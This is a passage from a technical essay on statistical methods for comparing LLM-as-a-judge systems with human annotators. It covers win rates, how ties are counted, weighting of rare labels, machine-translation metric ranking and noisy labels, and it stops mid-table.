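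An exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant items, even if they all favour the same judge. This limit affected *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which compared AI audio judges with people on deliberately damaged recordings. Seven of its 48 comparisons showed a difference when confidence intervals treated the two sets of answers as independent. Only two of the seven, both 8–0 splits, remained significant under the exact test. In three of the other five, every discordant clip favoured the same side, but there were too few clips to reach significance. Those three comparisons are inconclusive and are not evidence that the judges match people.

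With more discordant items, an approximation based on the chi-squared distribution is common. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to it at 25 discordant items, where it hardly differs from the exact test. Both give a p-value of 0.42 for the 15–10 split. The choice can still matter near a significance threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two language models on 10,042 questions and found a gap of 0.46 percentage points. The p-value was 0.049 with the approximation and 0.054 with the exact test. These figures imply roughly 550 discordant questions, so about 95% of the benchmark did not affect the test.

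The number of items a study needs also depends on how often the judges disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the 5% level, Kotawala's formula becomes

$$N^* \approx 7.85 \times \frac{(W_{AB}+W_{BA}) - (W_{AB}-W_{BA})^2}{(W_{AB}-W_{BA})^2}$$

Detecting a five-point gap takes about 150 items if exactly one judge is correct on 5% of them, and about 780 if that happens on 25%. Two versions of one model with slightly different prompts probably need fewer items than two unrelated models with the same gap. Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, compared prompting methods on the same 400 MT-Bench items and put the smallest detectable gap at four to five points. By this formula, that means exactly one judge is correct on roughly a tenth of the items.

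### Graded labels and the size of errors

When errors vary in size, the judge that is closer to humans more often can still have the larger average error. Suppose judge A matches the human rating on six of ten summaries and is 4 points off on the other four, while judge B is 1 point off on all ten. A is closer on 60% of the summaries, but its mean error is 1.6 points and B's is 1. The win rate ignores how much closer one judge is than the other on each summary.

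Collecting more data doesn't settle the disagreement. If the same pattern continued over 200 summaries, A would have 120 wins and 80 losses, and the coin-toss test would favour A with a p-value of about 0.006. A paired t-test on the errors would favour B with a p-value below 0.0001. Both conclusions would be right, because A is closer more often and B is closer on average.

Head-to-head win rates can also fail to produce a ranking at all. Consider the errors of three judges on three items:

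| Judge | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A is closer than B on items 1 and 2, B is closer than C on items 1 and 3, and C is closer than A on items 2 and 3. Each judge beats one rival on two thirds of the items and loses to the other on two thirds. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with items in place of voters. All three judges make the same set of errors in a different order, so their mean errors are equal, and so are the probabilities of superiority if one draws the two judges' errors independently. The cycle comes entirely from which error each judge makes on which item.

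No three-judge cycle can be more lopsided than this one. On any single item, at most two of these can be true: A is closer than B, B is closer than C, and C is closer than A. The three win rates therefore add up to at most 2, so at least one of them is no higher than two thirds. This makes cycles mainly a risk when judges are similar in quality, which is unfortunately when researchers most need help choosing between them.

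### When ρ reverses a direct comparison

Ranking judges by ρ avoids cycles because each judge gets one number, but the ranking may contradict both the head-to-head win rate and the mean error. For example, suppose a held-out annotator and judge A both have an error of 2 on each of three items, while judge B has errors of 0, 0 and 3. A ties with the annotator every time, so its ρ is 1. B beats the annotator on two items and loses on one, so its ρ is 0.67. A therefore ranks higher, even though B is closer than A on two of the three items and has a mean error of 1, compared with 2 for A.

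A complete panel of three annotators can produce exactly these numbers:

| Item | Annotators' ratings | Mean | Judge A (error) | Judge B (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 5 | 3 | 5 (2) | 3 (0) |
| 2 | 2, 2, 5 | 3 | 5 (2) | 3 (0) |
| 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 4 | 2 (2) | 1 (3) |

On every item, judge A gives the same rating as the one annotator who differs from the other two. A and the held-out annotator are then always equally far from the mean of the remaining two, so all nine comparisons are ties. Judge B gives the panel's exact mean on the first two items and beats all three annotators on both, but loses to all three on the last item.

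The generous treatment of ties makes this case look worse, but the problem would remain without it. If A's errors in the simpler example were 1.5 instead of 2, A would beat the annotator outright on every item. Its ρ would still be 1, and B would still be closer on two items and have the lower mean error. This happens because ρ counts only whether a judge does at least as well as the annotator on each item, not by how much, so when both judges do, the closer one gets no extra credit.

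The judge that always sides with the dissenter, which has a ρ of 1 and an accuracy of 0, gives a more extreme reversal. Suppose three annotators split two to one on each of ten items, and a rival judge gives the majority label on nine of them and a label nobody chose on the tenth. The rival loses only to the two majority annotators on the tenth item, so its ρ is 0.93. This is lower than the first judge's ρ, even though the rival has an accuracy of 0.9 and is closer to the panel on nine of the ten items.

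These reversals make it hard to defend Calderon and colleagues' advice to choose between judges by ρ, at least when the judges have labelled the same items and can be compared directly without extra labelling.

### The dispute over Pitman closeness

Statisticians argued about cycles and error size long before automated judges existed. Robert, Hwang and Strawderman (1993), in *Is Pitman Closeness a Reasonable Criterion*, concluded that the criterion should be used "very cautiously, if ever". They called its possible cycles the most dramatic of several paradoxes and showed that it can conflict with decision theory, which assigns a loss to each error and minimises the expected loss.

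*Pitman's Closeness Criterion and Shrinkage Estimates of the Variance and the S.D.* (Yatracos, 2011) describes their other objections and the replies. One objection was that the probability is hard to calculate, because it depends on how the two estimators vary together. Another was that the criterion may rest on what happens in barely more than half of all possible samples and ignore the rest. Five sets of commentators responded, some in favour of the criterion and some against. Casella and Wells hoped people would stop using it, and Robert and his co-authors agreed in their rejoinder.

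C. R. Rao disagreed, and changed the probabilities in one of their examples so that the first estimator was closer with probability $1-10^{-23}$, while the second still had the lower expected loss if the loss grew faster than the error. He wrote that Robert and his co-authors might recommend the second, but "a shrewd businessman may prefer" the first. Rao wanted to keep closeness as one criterion among several, except when the customer has a specific loss function in mind. Yatracos points out that the rejoinder didn't address this example.

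Yatracos gives a less contrived example. To estimate the variance of a normal population from $n$ observations, one can divide the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean by $n$ or by $n+1$. Dividing by $n+1$ always gives the lower mean squared error, but dividing by $n$ gives the closer estimate in 76% of samples with five observations and 59% with 50. Most samples underestimate the variance, so shrinking the estimate further usually makes it worse. But it also reduces the occasional large overestimates, which contribute most to the squared error.

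Adjusting a judge for strictness can have the same effect. Suppose a judge matches people on six of ten summaries and is 4 points too low on the other four. Adding a point to every score reduces the mean squared error from 6.4 to 4.2, but moves the judge further from the human rating on six summaries. It also raises the mean absolute error from 1.6 to 1.8, so whether the "average error" falls depends on how it is measured. The adjustment closest to the median gap between people and judge does best on win rate, while the one closest to the mean gap has the lowest mean squared error. According to Yoo, Pitman thought his criterion suited estimators that are too high as often as they are too low.

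The two criteria can agree. Stein showed that when several means are estimated at once, shrinking all the estimates towards a common point can lower the total squared error. Sen, Kubokawa and Saleh (1989) prove in *The Stein Paradox in the Sense of the Pitman Measure of Closeness* that such estimators also win under a suitable version of Pitman closeness. Cycles don't always arise, either. Yatracos finds none among estimates that shrink the same starting value by increasing amounts, and judges that differ only by a constant offset can't form one.

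Some of these objections are weaker for automated judges. The win rate is easy to calculate from the labels. Rao's example needs a very rare, very large error, which a rating scale rules out. With whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 and one human rating per item, a win reduces the error by at least 1 point and a loss increases it by at most 4, so a judge with more than four wins for every loss must have the lower mean absolute error. For mean squared error, the same argument requires more than 16 wins for every loss. With only two labels, a win and a loss always have the same size, so any lead in wins is enough, as in the right-or-wrong case. However, the objection about error size still applies to most close contests between judges, where the ratio of wins to losses is well below four to one.

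### Choosing between frequency and average error

Rao's exception seems the best guide. If the researcher knows how much harm errors of each size do, the right measure is the average harm. In scoring skin lesions for signs of melanoma, one error of 4 points may do far more harm than four errors of 1 point, which favors squared error or a steeper penalty. In other applications, an error of 1 point may be harmless and anything larger a failure. Ranking judges by their share of failures then produces no cycles. By that standard, the judge with six exact matches and four errors of 4 points fails on 40% of items, while the judge that is always 1 point off fails on none.

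Average error is also the more relevant of the two when the judge's scores will be averaged, for instance to report the quality of a summarisation system. A few large errors can shift that average a lot, even if the judge is usually closer to people than the other judge is. Errors in opposite directions cancel, though, so the mean signed difference also matters.

How often a judge is closer is the right measure when someone will rely on a single label and wants the best chance of having picked the better judge for it. It is also useful when the sizes of the errors aren't trustworthy. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) makes this argument about using a judge to compare two systems. In a sample of 480 chatbot responses, a small model gave 61% of them the same score, 0.85 out of 1, and its scores correlated at only 0.39 with those of a stronger model. When the small model scored two responses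 differently, it agreed with the stronger one 73.6% of the time about which was better. Sood concludes that such a judge is better at comparing responses than at measuring them, but adds that wins alone aren't enough for safety thresholds or cost-benefit calculations.

The argument applies only partly to comparing two judges, because judging which of them is closer to a person can require knowing the distances between ratings, while judging which of two responses is better requires only their order. If the human rating is 3 and the judges give 4 and 5, the first is closer on any scale that keeps the order. If they give 2 and 5, the first is closer only if the step from 2 to 3 is smaller than the two steps from 3 to 5. On a scale where 2 means "unusable" and everything from 3 up means "acceptable", many people would say the second judge was closer.

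## Ties and lopsided labels

A judge ties with an annotator whenever both give an item the same label, so if most items should get the same label, most comparisons are ties. A judge's result can then depend more on how a measure counts ties than on how well the judge labels items.

The word "tie" covers three things. Two labels of one item tie if their alignment scores are equal, whether both labels are good or both are bad. A person gives a tie verdict after comparing two chatbot responses and finding them equally good. That verdict is a label like any other, so a judge can match it or miss it. Tied scores occur when an automatic metric gives two texts the same number, perhaps only because its scale is coarse.

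### The ρ of an ordinary annotator

Suppose a judge is statistically just another annotator, and a share $t$ of its comparisons are ties. Neither side has an advantage, so the judge wins half of the remaining comparisons and loses half. Since ρ counts ties as wins,

$$\rho = \frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

Without ties, this baseline is 0.50. With 60% ties it is 0.80, and with 90% it is 0.95. A judge with a ρ of 0.80 can therefore be well ahead of the annotators, level with them or behind them.

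For any judge with $w$ wins and $l$ losses, as shares of all comparisons, the distance from the baseline is

$$\rho - \frac{1+t}{2} = \frac{w-l}{2}$$

When a share $t$ of comparisons are ties, the judge's advantage probability ρ minus $(1+t)/2$ is half of the judge's lead, the quantity that the alt-test examines. With a cost allowance of ε and enough items, a judge can pass once its ρ is above $(1+t-\varepsilon)/2$. At 60% ties and an ε of 0.2, this threshold is 0.70.

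Calderon and colleagues give ρ and ω in their main results but no tie shares. The rate at which two annotators agree sets a lower limit on a typical annotator's ρ, because identical labels always tie. On CEBaB-A, where crowdworkers labelled the sentiment of restaurant reviews, two annotators agree 86% of the time, so a typical annotator's ρ would be at least 0.93. Mistral-v3, a small open model, had a ρ of 0.81 and passed against only one of the ten crowdworkers. On the tangram descriptions, exact ties must be rare because the alignment scores are averages of text similarities, so a typical annotator's ρ is close to 0.50. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a ρ of only 0.61 there and passed against about two thirds of the annotators. Both tests used an ε of 0.1.

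### Four ways to count a tie

There are four common ways to handle ties: counting each as a full win, as in ρ; counting each as half a win; dropping them and dividing the wins by the wins plus losses; or reporting wins, ties and losses separately.

| Result | Full credit | Half credit | Ties dropped | Wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wins, 9 ties, 0 losses | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 25% / 75% / 0% |
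| 4 wins, 8 ties, 0 losses | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 33% / 67% / 0% |
| 10 wins, 90 ties, 0 losses | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 10% / 90% / 0% |
| 55 wins, 0 ties, 45 losses | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 55% / 0% / 45% |

The first two rows are the two judges from the earlier four-item example. Both get a perfect score whether ties earn full credit or are dropped. When ties earn half credit, the judge that never went against a majority scores slightly higher.

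Half credit equals $(1+w-l)/2$, so its baseline is 0.50 however many ties there are. This makes it the best of the three single numbers, but in the last two rows it gives the same 0.55 to a judge that is never worse than its opponent and to one that is worse on 45 items out of 100. The evidence of a difference is also much stronger for the 10–0 split (p = 0.002 in a coin-toss test) than for the 55–45 split (p = 0.37). Reporting the shares of wins, ties and losses keeps this information and lets readers calculate any of the other scores.

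Even the three shares don't distinguish between kinds of ties. In three of the nine ties in the first row, the judge and the held-out annotator each match both remaining annotators. In four they each match one, and in two they each match neither. Ties where they match neither become frequent when noisy annotators choose among many categories, so Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy against the majority label as well.

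### Tie verdicts on MT-Bench

As mentioned earlier, GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench is much lower when tie verdicts count. The 2023 figures from Zheng and colleagues show a similar drop between two people. They cover the first question of each conversation, with the number of votes compared in brackets:

| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
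| Two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

The higher figures, which exclude ties, became better known, and the paper's abstract cites agreement of "over 80%". Excluding ties raises agreement because it removes about a third of the votes, and those are the hard ones. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. The figures imply that when either GPT-4 or a person declared a tie, the other did too only about a third of the time. For two people, the share was a little over a quarter.

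A higher chance rate explains only part of the rise. If we correct both figures for the chance rates in the table, GPT-4's agreement still rises from 0.49 to 0.70.

Some of GPT-4's ties also came from inconsistent verdicts rather than a judgment that the answers were equally good. Zheng and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and counted a tie if the verdict changed. A judge that always prefers the first answer would therefore tie on every pair, and dropping ties hides this weakness. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people 64% of the time with ties included, and Claude 53%. Without ties, the figures were 87% and 84%, so the gap shrank from 11 points to 3. Claude had given a firm verdict on far fewer pairs, and its comparison kept only 1,475 votes while GPT-4's kept 1,944, out of about 3,060 each.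 These models are long out of date, but when ties are dropped, a judge can still improve its score by declining to decide the difficult items.

### The SummEval consistency ratings

Most of the summaries in SummEval contain no factual errors, and 89% of the experts' consistency ratings are a 5. Calderon and colleagues ran six models on these ratings, with the following results:

| Judge | Share of 5s | ρ | Pearson correlation |
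|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v3 | 97% | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 58% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18% | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Mistral-v3 passed against all three experts, and no other model passed against any. Calderon and colleagues put the other models' ρ at around 0.45, though the range is wide. For all four qualities combined, Mistral-v3 also had the highest ρ, 0.62, although its correlation was only 0.12.

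They see this partly as a point in favour of ρ. Mistral-v3 was the only model whose ratings were as lopsided as the experts', while the others were much too strict, and a correlation doesn't measure strictness. A low correlation can be misleading when nearly all ratings are equal. If two raters each give a 5 to 99 of 100 summaries and a 4 to the other one, but choose different summaries for the 4, they agree on 98% of the summaries, yet their ratings have a correlation of −0.01.

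Strictness is also a real fault, and it is fairly easy to correct. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's share of 5s on consistency from 31% to 84%. In tests on samples of 100 items from all four qualities, its average ρ rose from 0.53 to 0.79 and its correlation from 0.49 to 0.60.

But a high ρ here is weak evidence that a judge can recognise an inconsistent summary. Ranking the judges by ρ gives the same order as ranking them by their share of 5s, except that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini swap places. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that gives every summary a 5 would pass. It would tie with every expert who gave a 5, so its ρ would be at least 0.89, which is higher than Mistral-v3's.

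Mistral-v3 wasn't level with the experts either. It gave a 5 to 97% of the summaries and the experts gave a 5 to 89%, so at least 86% of the comparisons were ties at 5. Since ρ was 0.87, the model won at most about 1% of comparisons and lost 13%. It trailed the average expert by about 0.12 but passed because the allowance for the cost of experts is 0.2. It rated only 3% of the summaries below 5, so it can have marked down at most about a quarter of the 11% that the experts marked down.

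### Weighting the rare labels

To deal with lopsided labels, Calderon and colleagues propose inverse-probability weighting, which counts an item more heavily if its label is rare. For each held-out annotator $j$, the majority label of the remaining annotators serves as the item's correct label. If annotator $j$ labelled $n_j$ items, and $n_{y,j}$ of them have the correct label $y$, each of those gets the weight

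$$\pi_{y,j} = \frac{n_j}{n_{y,j}}$$

and the advantage probability becomes a weighted average:

$$\rho_j^{f,\pi} = \frac{\sum_i \pi_{y_i,j}\, W_{i,j}}{\sum_i \pi_{y_i,j}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of item $i$, and $W_{i,j}$ is 1 if the judge wins or ties on that item and 0 if it loses. The weights of the items with each label now add up to $n_j$, so every label counts equally, as in balanced accuracy. The test for ω uses the same weights.

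On the consistency ratings, the majority labels are 1 for 2% of the summaries, 2 for 7%, 3 for 2% and 5 for 89%. A judge that always says 5 would keep its full score on the summaries labeled 5. If it lost on the rest, its weighted ρ would be 0.25, so the weighting removes its advantage. Weighted results for Mistral-v3 would have been the natural test of this, but Calderon and colleagues don't report them.

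The cost is precision, because a few items now decide the result. Calderon and colleagues measure this with an effective sample size:

$$n^{\pi} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \pi_{y_i,j}\right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_{y_i,j}^2}$$

If the held-out majorities are distributed like the labels above, the 1,600 summaries are worth about 220 equally weighted ones. A sample of 100, the upper end of what Calderon and colleagues usually consider enough, would be worth about 14, fewer than the 30 needed for the t-test. A very rare label makes this much worse. If two of the 1,600 summaries had a majority label of 4, they would carry a fifth of the total weight and the effective sample size would fall to about 44, so a single careless rating could noticeably change the result. Merging the ratings into "5" and "below 5" before weighting would be safer.

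With three annotators, the correct label comes from only two people, and if they disagree there is no majority. Such disagreement is common with graded ratings.

Weighting also doesn't change how ties count. If a judge never loses, $W_{i,j}$ is 1 on every item and its ρ is 1 under any set of weights, so the judge that always sides with the dissenter still gets a perfect score. The baseline for the weighted ρ is still $(1+t)/2$, where $t$ is now the weighted share of ties. A researcher who needs to correct for both lopsided labels and the credit that ties receive would do better to apply the weights to $w-l$.

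### Ties in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have compared automated judges, which they call metrics, for much longer. WMT, an annual conference in the field, has held a competition for them since 2008. The usual task is to check whether a metric ranks two translations of the same passage in the same order as human scores do.

People often give two translations the same score. In the 2022 competition, experts counted and weighted the errors in each translation, so any two flawless translations tied. For English to German, 53% of the pairs were tied, most of them because neither translation had an error. Among the automatic metrics, COMET-22, which predicts a score with many decimals, tied 1.3% of pairs, while GEMBA-GPT-4, which asks GPT-4 for a score, tied 70%.

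WMT had mostly used variants of Kendall's correlation, each with its own rule for ties. None of them rewarded a metric for giving equal scores to two translations that people also scored equally. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) illustrates the problem with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets 14 of the 15 pairs right. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and gets 9 right, because it separates six pairs that should be tied. Three of the variants give the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78.

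Ties could also remove difficult passages from a metric's average correlation. If a metric gives every translation of a passage the same score, the correlation for that passage is undefined, and WMT left such passages out of the average. MaTESe, a metric with many tied scores, had a correlation of 0.281 over 773 passages and ranked above Metric-X, which had 0.270 over 1,133. On those 773 passages, Metric-X had 0.296. Deutsch and colleagues could raise Metric-X's correlation substantially just by rounding its scores into a few groups.

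Their alternative is the share of pairs that the metric gets right, including ties:

$$acc_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

$C$ counts the pairs that the metric and people rank the same way, and $D$ counts those they rank in opposite ways. $T_h$ counts the pairs that only people tie, $T_m$ those that only the metric ties, and $T_{hm}$ those that both tie. A matching tie gets full credit here, which is reasonable because "equally good" is the right answer for that pair. With alignment scores, a tie only means that neither label is closer to the others, so half credit is more suitable.

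This measure would be unfair to metrics like COMET-22, whose scores are almost never exactly equal, so Deutsch and colleagues add a step called tie calibration. The algorithm computes the difference between the metric's scores for every pair and tries each difference as a threshold. It counts pairs whose scores differ by less than the threshold as tied, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

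The choice of measure changed the English–German ranking considerably. The table shows the ranks of three metrics, and of a dummy metric that ties everything, among 18 entries:

| Metric | Kendall, as used in 2021–22 | Kendall, as used in 2017–20 | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 1 | 15 | 6 (0.573) |
| MaTESe | 2 | 16 | 4 (0.582) |
| Metric-X | 4 | 1 | 1 (0.605) |
| Ties everything | 17 | 18 | 18 (0.534) |

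The older variant counted a metric's tie as an error whenever people had a preference, so metrics could gain by breaking their ties at random. Calibrated accuracy removes that incentive. But the dummy metric ties every pair, just as a judge that always says 5 would. It still scores 0.534, only seven points below the best score, because it is right whenever people see no difference. The algorithm can choose a threshold high enough to tie every pair, so even a useless metric should score no lower than the dummy. The metric REUSE had a slightly negative Kendall correlation with the human scores, and its calibrated accuracy equalled the dummy's to three decimals. A report of calibrated accuracy should therefore include the share of human ties, just as a report of ρ should include its baseline.

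The threshold is also fitted to the human scores on which the metric is tested. Deutsch and colleagues defend this as making the comparison fair, and they checked whether thresholds transfer between the 2021 and 2022 data. For the metric BLEURT-20 on English to German, using the other year's threshold changed the accuracy by about 2%. On Chinese to English the threshold transferred poorly, probably because the share of human ties had risen from 23% to 41%. A threshold also can't produce a consistent ranking of individual translations. With a threshold of 1, scores of 1.0 and 1.8 are tied, and so are 1.8 and 2.6, but 1.0 and 2.6 are not.

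Later critics object more to the focus on order than to the treatment of ties. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) objects that calibrated accuracy, like Kendall's correlation, treats a slight preference the same as a large one, so small errors on nearly equal translations can affect the result. Critics of Pitman closeness made the same objection earlier. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) avoids the problem of ties by comparing only whole translation systems, whose average scores are rarely tied.

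WMT adopted calibrated accuracy in 2023 and still used it for individual translations in 2025, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). For whole systems, it uses soft pairwise accuracy. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, by contrast, uses a Kendall correlation for individual translations.

The 2025 competition included a deliberately blind metric that uses only the original text. It must give all translations of a passage the same score, so its calibrated accuracy of 0.193 is roughly the share of pairs that people tied. That share was far higher in the 2022 English–German data, partly because most annotators in 2025 used a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking whole systems, but on individual translations it scored 0.489, below the 0.554 of chrF, a simple count of shared character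 sequences. Lavie and colleagues leave the cause open, but coarse scores may be part of it, because tie calibration can create ties but can't break them. A language model that gives 85 to two translations gets no credit if people preferred one of them.

WMT (2026) added a more practical task with lopsided labels, in which metrics must identify translations with no errors. WMT scores the task with the Matthews correlation, the Pearson correlation between two yes/no labels, so a metric that labels every translation error-free scores zero. Teams that enter a metric with numeric scores must submit their threshold with it, before the human labels are complete.

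## Noisy labels: algebra and simulations

Human annotators make mistakes, and a judge that gives the correct answer on a mislabelled item is marked wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to the judges' answers, they shrink the gap between two judges' scores, but the better judge still scores higher on average. If people and one of the judges tend to make the same mistakes, the worse judge can score higher. Both results assume that every item has one correct label, which isn't true of tasks where people can reasonably disagree.

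### Random mistakes

Suppose there are two possible labels, and the annotators give the wrong one on a share η of items regardless of what a judge says. A judge with a true accuracy of $a$ matches the human label when both are right, on a share $a(1-\eta)$ of items, and when both are wrong, on a share $(1-a)\eta$. Two wrong answers always match because there is only one wrong label to give. The measured accuracy is therefore

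$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta = \eta + a(1-2\eta)$$

With η = 0.2, judges with true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.85 have measured accuracies of 0.74 and 0.71. The order stays the same as long as the annotators are right more often than wrong, but the gap shrinks from five points to three.

The gap between head-to-head counts shrinks in the same way. A wrong label changes which of two disagreeing judges is counted as right, but not whether they disagree. If the better judge alone is right on 15% of items and the weaker one alone on 10%, the measured shares are 14% and 11%. The share of discordant items stays at 25%, while the gap falls to 0.6 of its true size. The number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the comparison takes about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many, or roughly 2,200 instead of 780 by the formula given earlier.

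To choose between two judges on a fixed labelling budget, a researcher would do better to label more items once each than to collect several labels per item, even though several labels reduce the noise. Three annotators who each make independent mistakes on 20% of items produce a wrong majority label on 10.4%. The comparison then needs only 1.6 times as many items as it would with perfect labels, but each item needs three labels, so it takes 4.8 times as many labels in total. With a single label per item, it takes 2.8 times as many.

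The drawback is that single labels give no estimate of η, so it makes sense to have a second person label part of the sample. If two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, they agree on a share $A = 1 - 2\eta + 2\eta^2$ of items. It follows that $1-2\eta = \sqrt{2A-1}$, and a measured accuracy $m$ can be corrected with

$$a = \frac12 + \frac{m - \frac12}{\sqrt{2A-1}}$$

Annotators who agree on 68% of items have an η of 0.2, and correcting for this raises a measured accuracy of 0.74 to 0.90. If the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, the formula overestimates their accuracy, because they agree more often than equally accurate annotators who err independently.

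A judge's errors cause a similar problem when researchers use it to compare chatbots. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tested three judges, GPT-4.1, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5, on Chatbot Arena. The uncorrected win rates were biased and sometimes ranked the chatbots differently from the human votes. A correction based on human labels for 10% of the data reduced the bias. If a judge made the same kinds of error at the same rate for every chatbot, the expected ranking would not change, so the differences in ranking must come from chance or from judges that treat some chatbots differently.

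### Shared mistakes

Let $e$ be the share of items a judge gets wrong and $s$ the share that both the judge and the annotators get wrong. With two labels, the measured accuracy is

$$1 - \eta - e + 2s$$

Each shared mistake counts twice, because it turns what would have been two separate mismatches into a match. Suppose annotators mislabel 20 of 100 summaries, judge A gets 10 wrong and judge B gets 15 wrong:

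| Judge | Mistakes | Shared with annotators | Matches with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unrelated mistakes | 10 | 2 | 74 |
| B, unrelated mistakes | 15 | 3 | 71 |
| B, two more shared mistakes | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| B, all mistakes shared | 15 | 15 | 95 |

Two more shared mistakes than chance would produce are enough to put the worse judge ahead. In general, the order reverses when the worse judge's shared mistakes exceed the better judge's by more than half the true gap. When that gap is small, ordinary causes can easily produce such a difference. For example, tired annotators and a weak judge may both overlook a factual error in a fluent summary.

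Better labels solve this problem. With two possible labels, they are needed only for the discordant items, because the judges agree on every other item and correcting its label would change both accuracies equally. Adding items only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain, and adding annotators doesn't help if they make the same mistakes.

### How noise affects the alt-test

Calderon and colleagues simulated the alt-test on data with known correct labels. They drew the category frequencies at random, then drew each item's correct label from those frequencies. Each simulated annotator gives the correct label with probability $1-\eta_h$ and otherwise draws a label from the same frequencies. The judge works the same way, with its own noise level, $\eta_f$.

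The noise level is higher than the error rate, because a random draw can be correct by luck. With four categories this happens 40% of the time on average, so a noise level of 0.5 gives an accuracy of about 70%. Two annotators with that noise level have a Cohen's kappa of around 0.2, compared with around 0.8 at a noise level of 0.1.

For each setting, Calderon and colleagues created 50 datasets with six annotators and 500 items. From each dataset they drew 50 samples of three annotators and between 30 and 200 items, which gives 2,500 runs at each sample size. When the judge was less noisy than the annotators by more than 0.3, it could pass even with a cost allowance of zero. When it was as noisy as the annotators, it passed with an allowance of 0.2 and fewer than 50 items, but not with allowances below 0.1. As described earlier, larger samples raised ω for good judges but only made ρ more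 precise.

A judge of fixed quality beat noisier annotators more easily. But when the difference in noise between judge and annotators was fixed, the judge needed more items to pass as both became noisier. Calderon and colleagues warn that high disagreement makes a pass less likely, which fits the second result but not the first. They advise researchers to report inter-annotator agreement, to use an allowance of at most 0.1 when agreement is low, and not to recruit weak annotators to help a judge pass.

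### Many categories and unreliable annotators

In another set of runs, Calderon and colleagues fixed the judge's noise at 0.2 and varied the number of categories. More categories made it harder for the judge to pass when the annotators were reliable, but easier when the annotators' noise was 0.4 or higher. The researchers attribute this to ties in which neither the judge nor the held-out annotator matches either of the other two annotators.

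The effect of such ties is easiest to see with so many categories that two wrong labels almost never coincide. Suppose there are three annotators with accuracy $a_h$ and a judge with accuracy $a_f$, and all make independent mistakes. The judge or the held-out annotator can then win only by being right while the other is wrong, and only if at least one of the remaining two annotators is also right. The difference that the alt-test examines is

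$$l_j - w_j = (a_h - a_f)\left[1-(1-a_h)^2\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the remaining annotators is right. It is 0.99 for annotators with an accuracy of 90%, but only 0.51 for those with an accuracy of 30%. Unreliable annotators therefore hide about half of the judge's shortfall. In this example, the judge is 25 points less accurate than the annotators in both columns:

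| | Reliable annotators | Unreliable annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' accuracy | 90% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 65% | 5% |
| Wins / ties / losses | 6.4% / 62.4% / 31.2% | 1.8% / 83.7% / 14.5% |
| ρ | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Losses minus wins | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The judge that is right on one item in twenty has the higher ρ. With an allowance of 0.2 and about 200 items, it would usually pass the alt-test, while the other judge would almost always fail. Both would fail with an allowance of 0.1, which supports the advice to use a small allowance with noisy annotators.

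But ties probably explain only part of the simulation result. More categories make a random draw less likely to be correct, which hurts noisy annotators more than a less noisy judge. With noise levels of 0.4 for the annotators and 0.2 for the judge, the judge's average lead in accuracy is about 7 points with two categories and 16 points with ten. So in those runs, the judge did become a better alternative to the annotators as the number of categories grew.

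### The Statistical Turing Test

Panel substitution replaces some of the human labels with the judge's and measures how much the panel's agreement changes, without counting item-by-item wins. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in its Statistical Turing Test, which checks whether a model can join a group of annotators without being statistically noticeable.

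The procedure first calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the human group. It then replaces each annotator in turn with the model, only on the items that annotator labelled, and recalculates alpha. To measure uncertainty, it repeats these calculations on several hundred bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the items with replacement. Within each sample, all groups use the same items.

The model passes if the average alpha of the mixed groups is neither much lower nor much higher than that of the human group. Two one-sided t-tests check this, and both must be significant. The allowed margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who label the same items. He and colleagues mention fractions of 0.5 and 0.8 but don't settle on one.

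They tried GPT-4o mini on 100 items from each of two datasets, one of film ratings (MovieLens) and one in which crowdworkers judged the truthfulness of political statements (PolitiFact). The human groups had 19 and 43 members. The table gives the larger of the two p-values, which decides the result:

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
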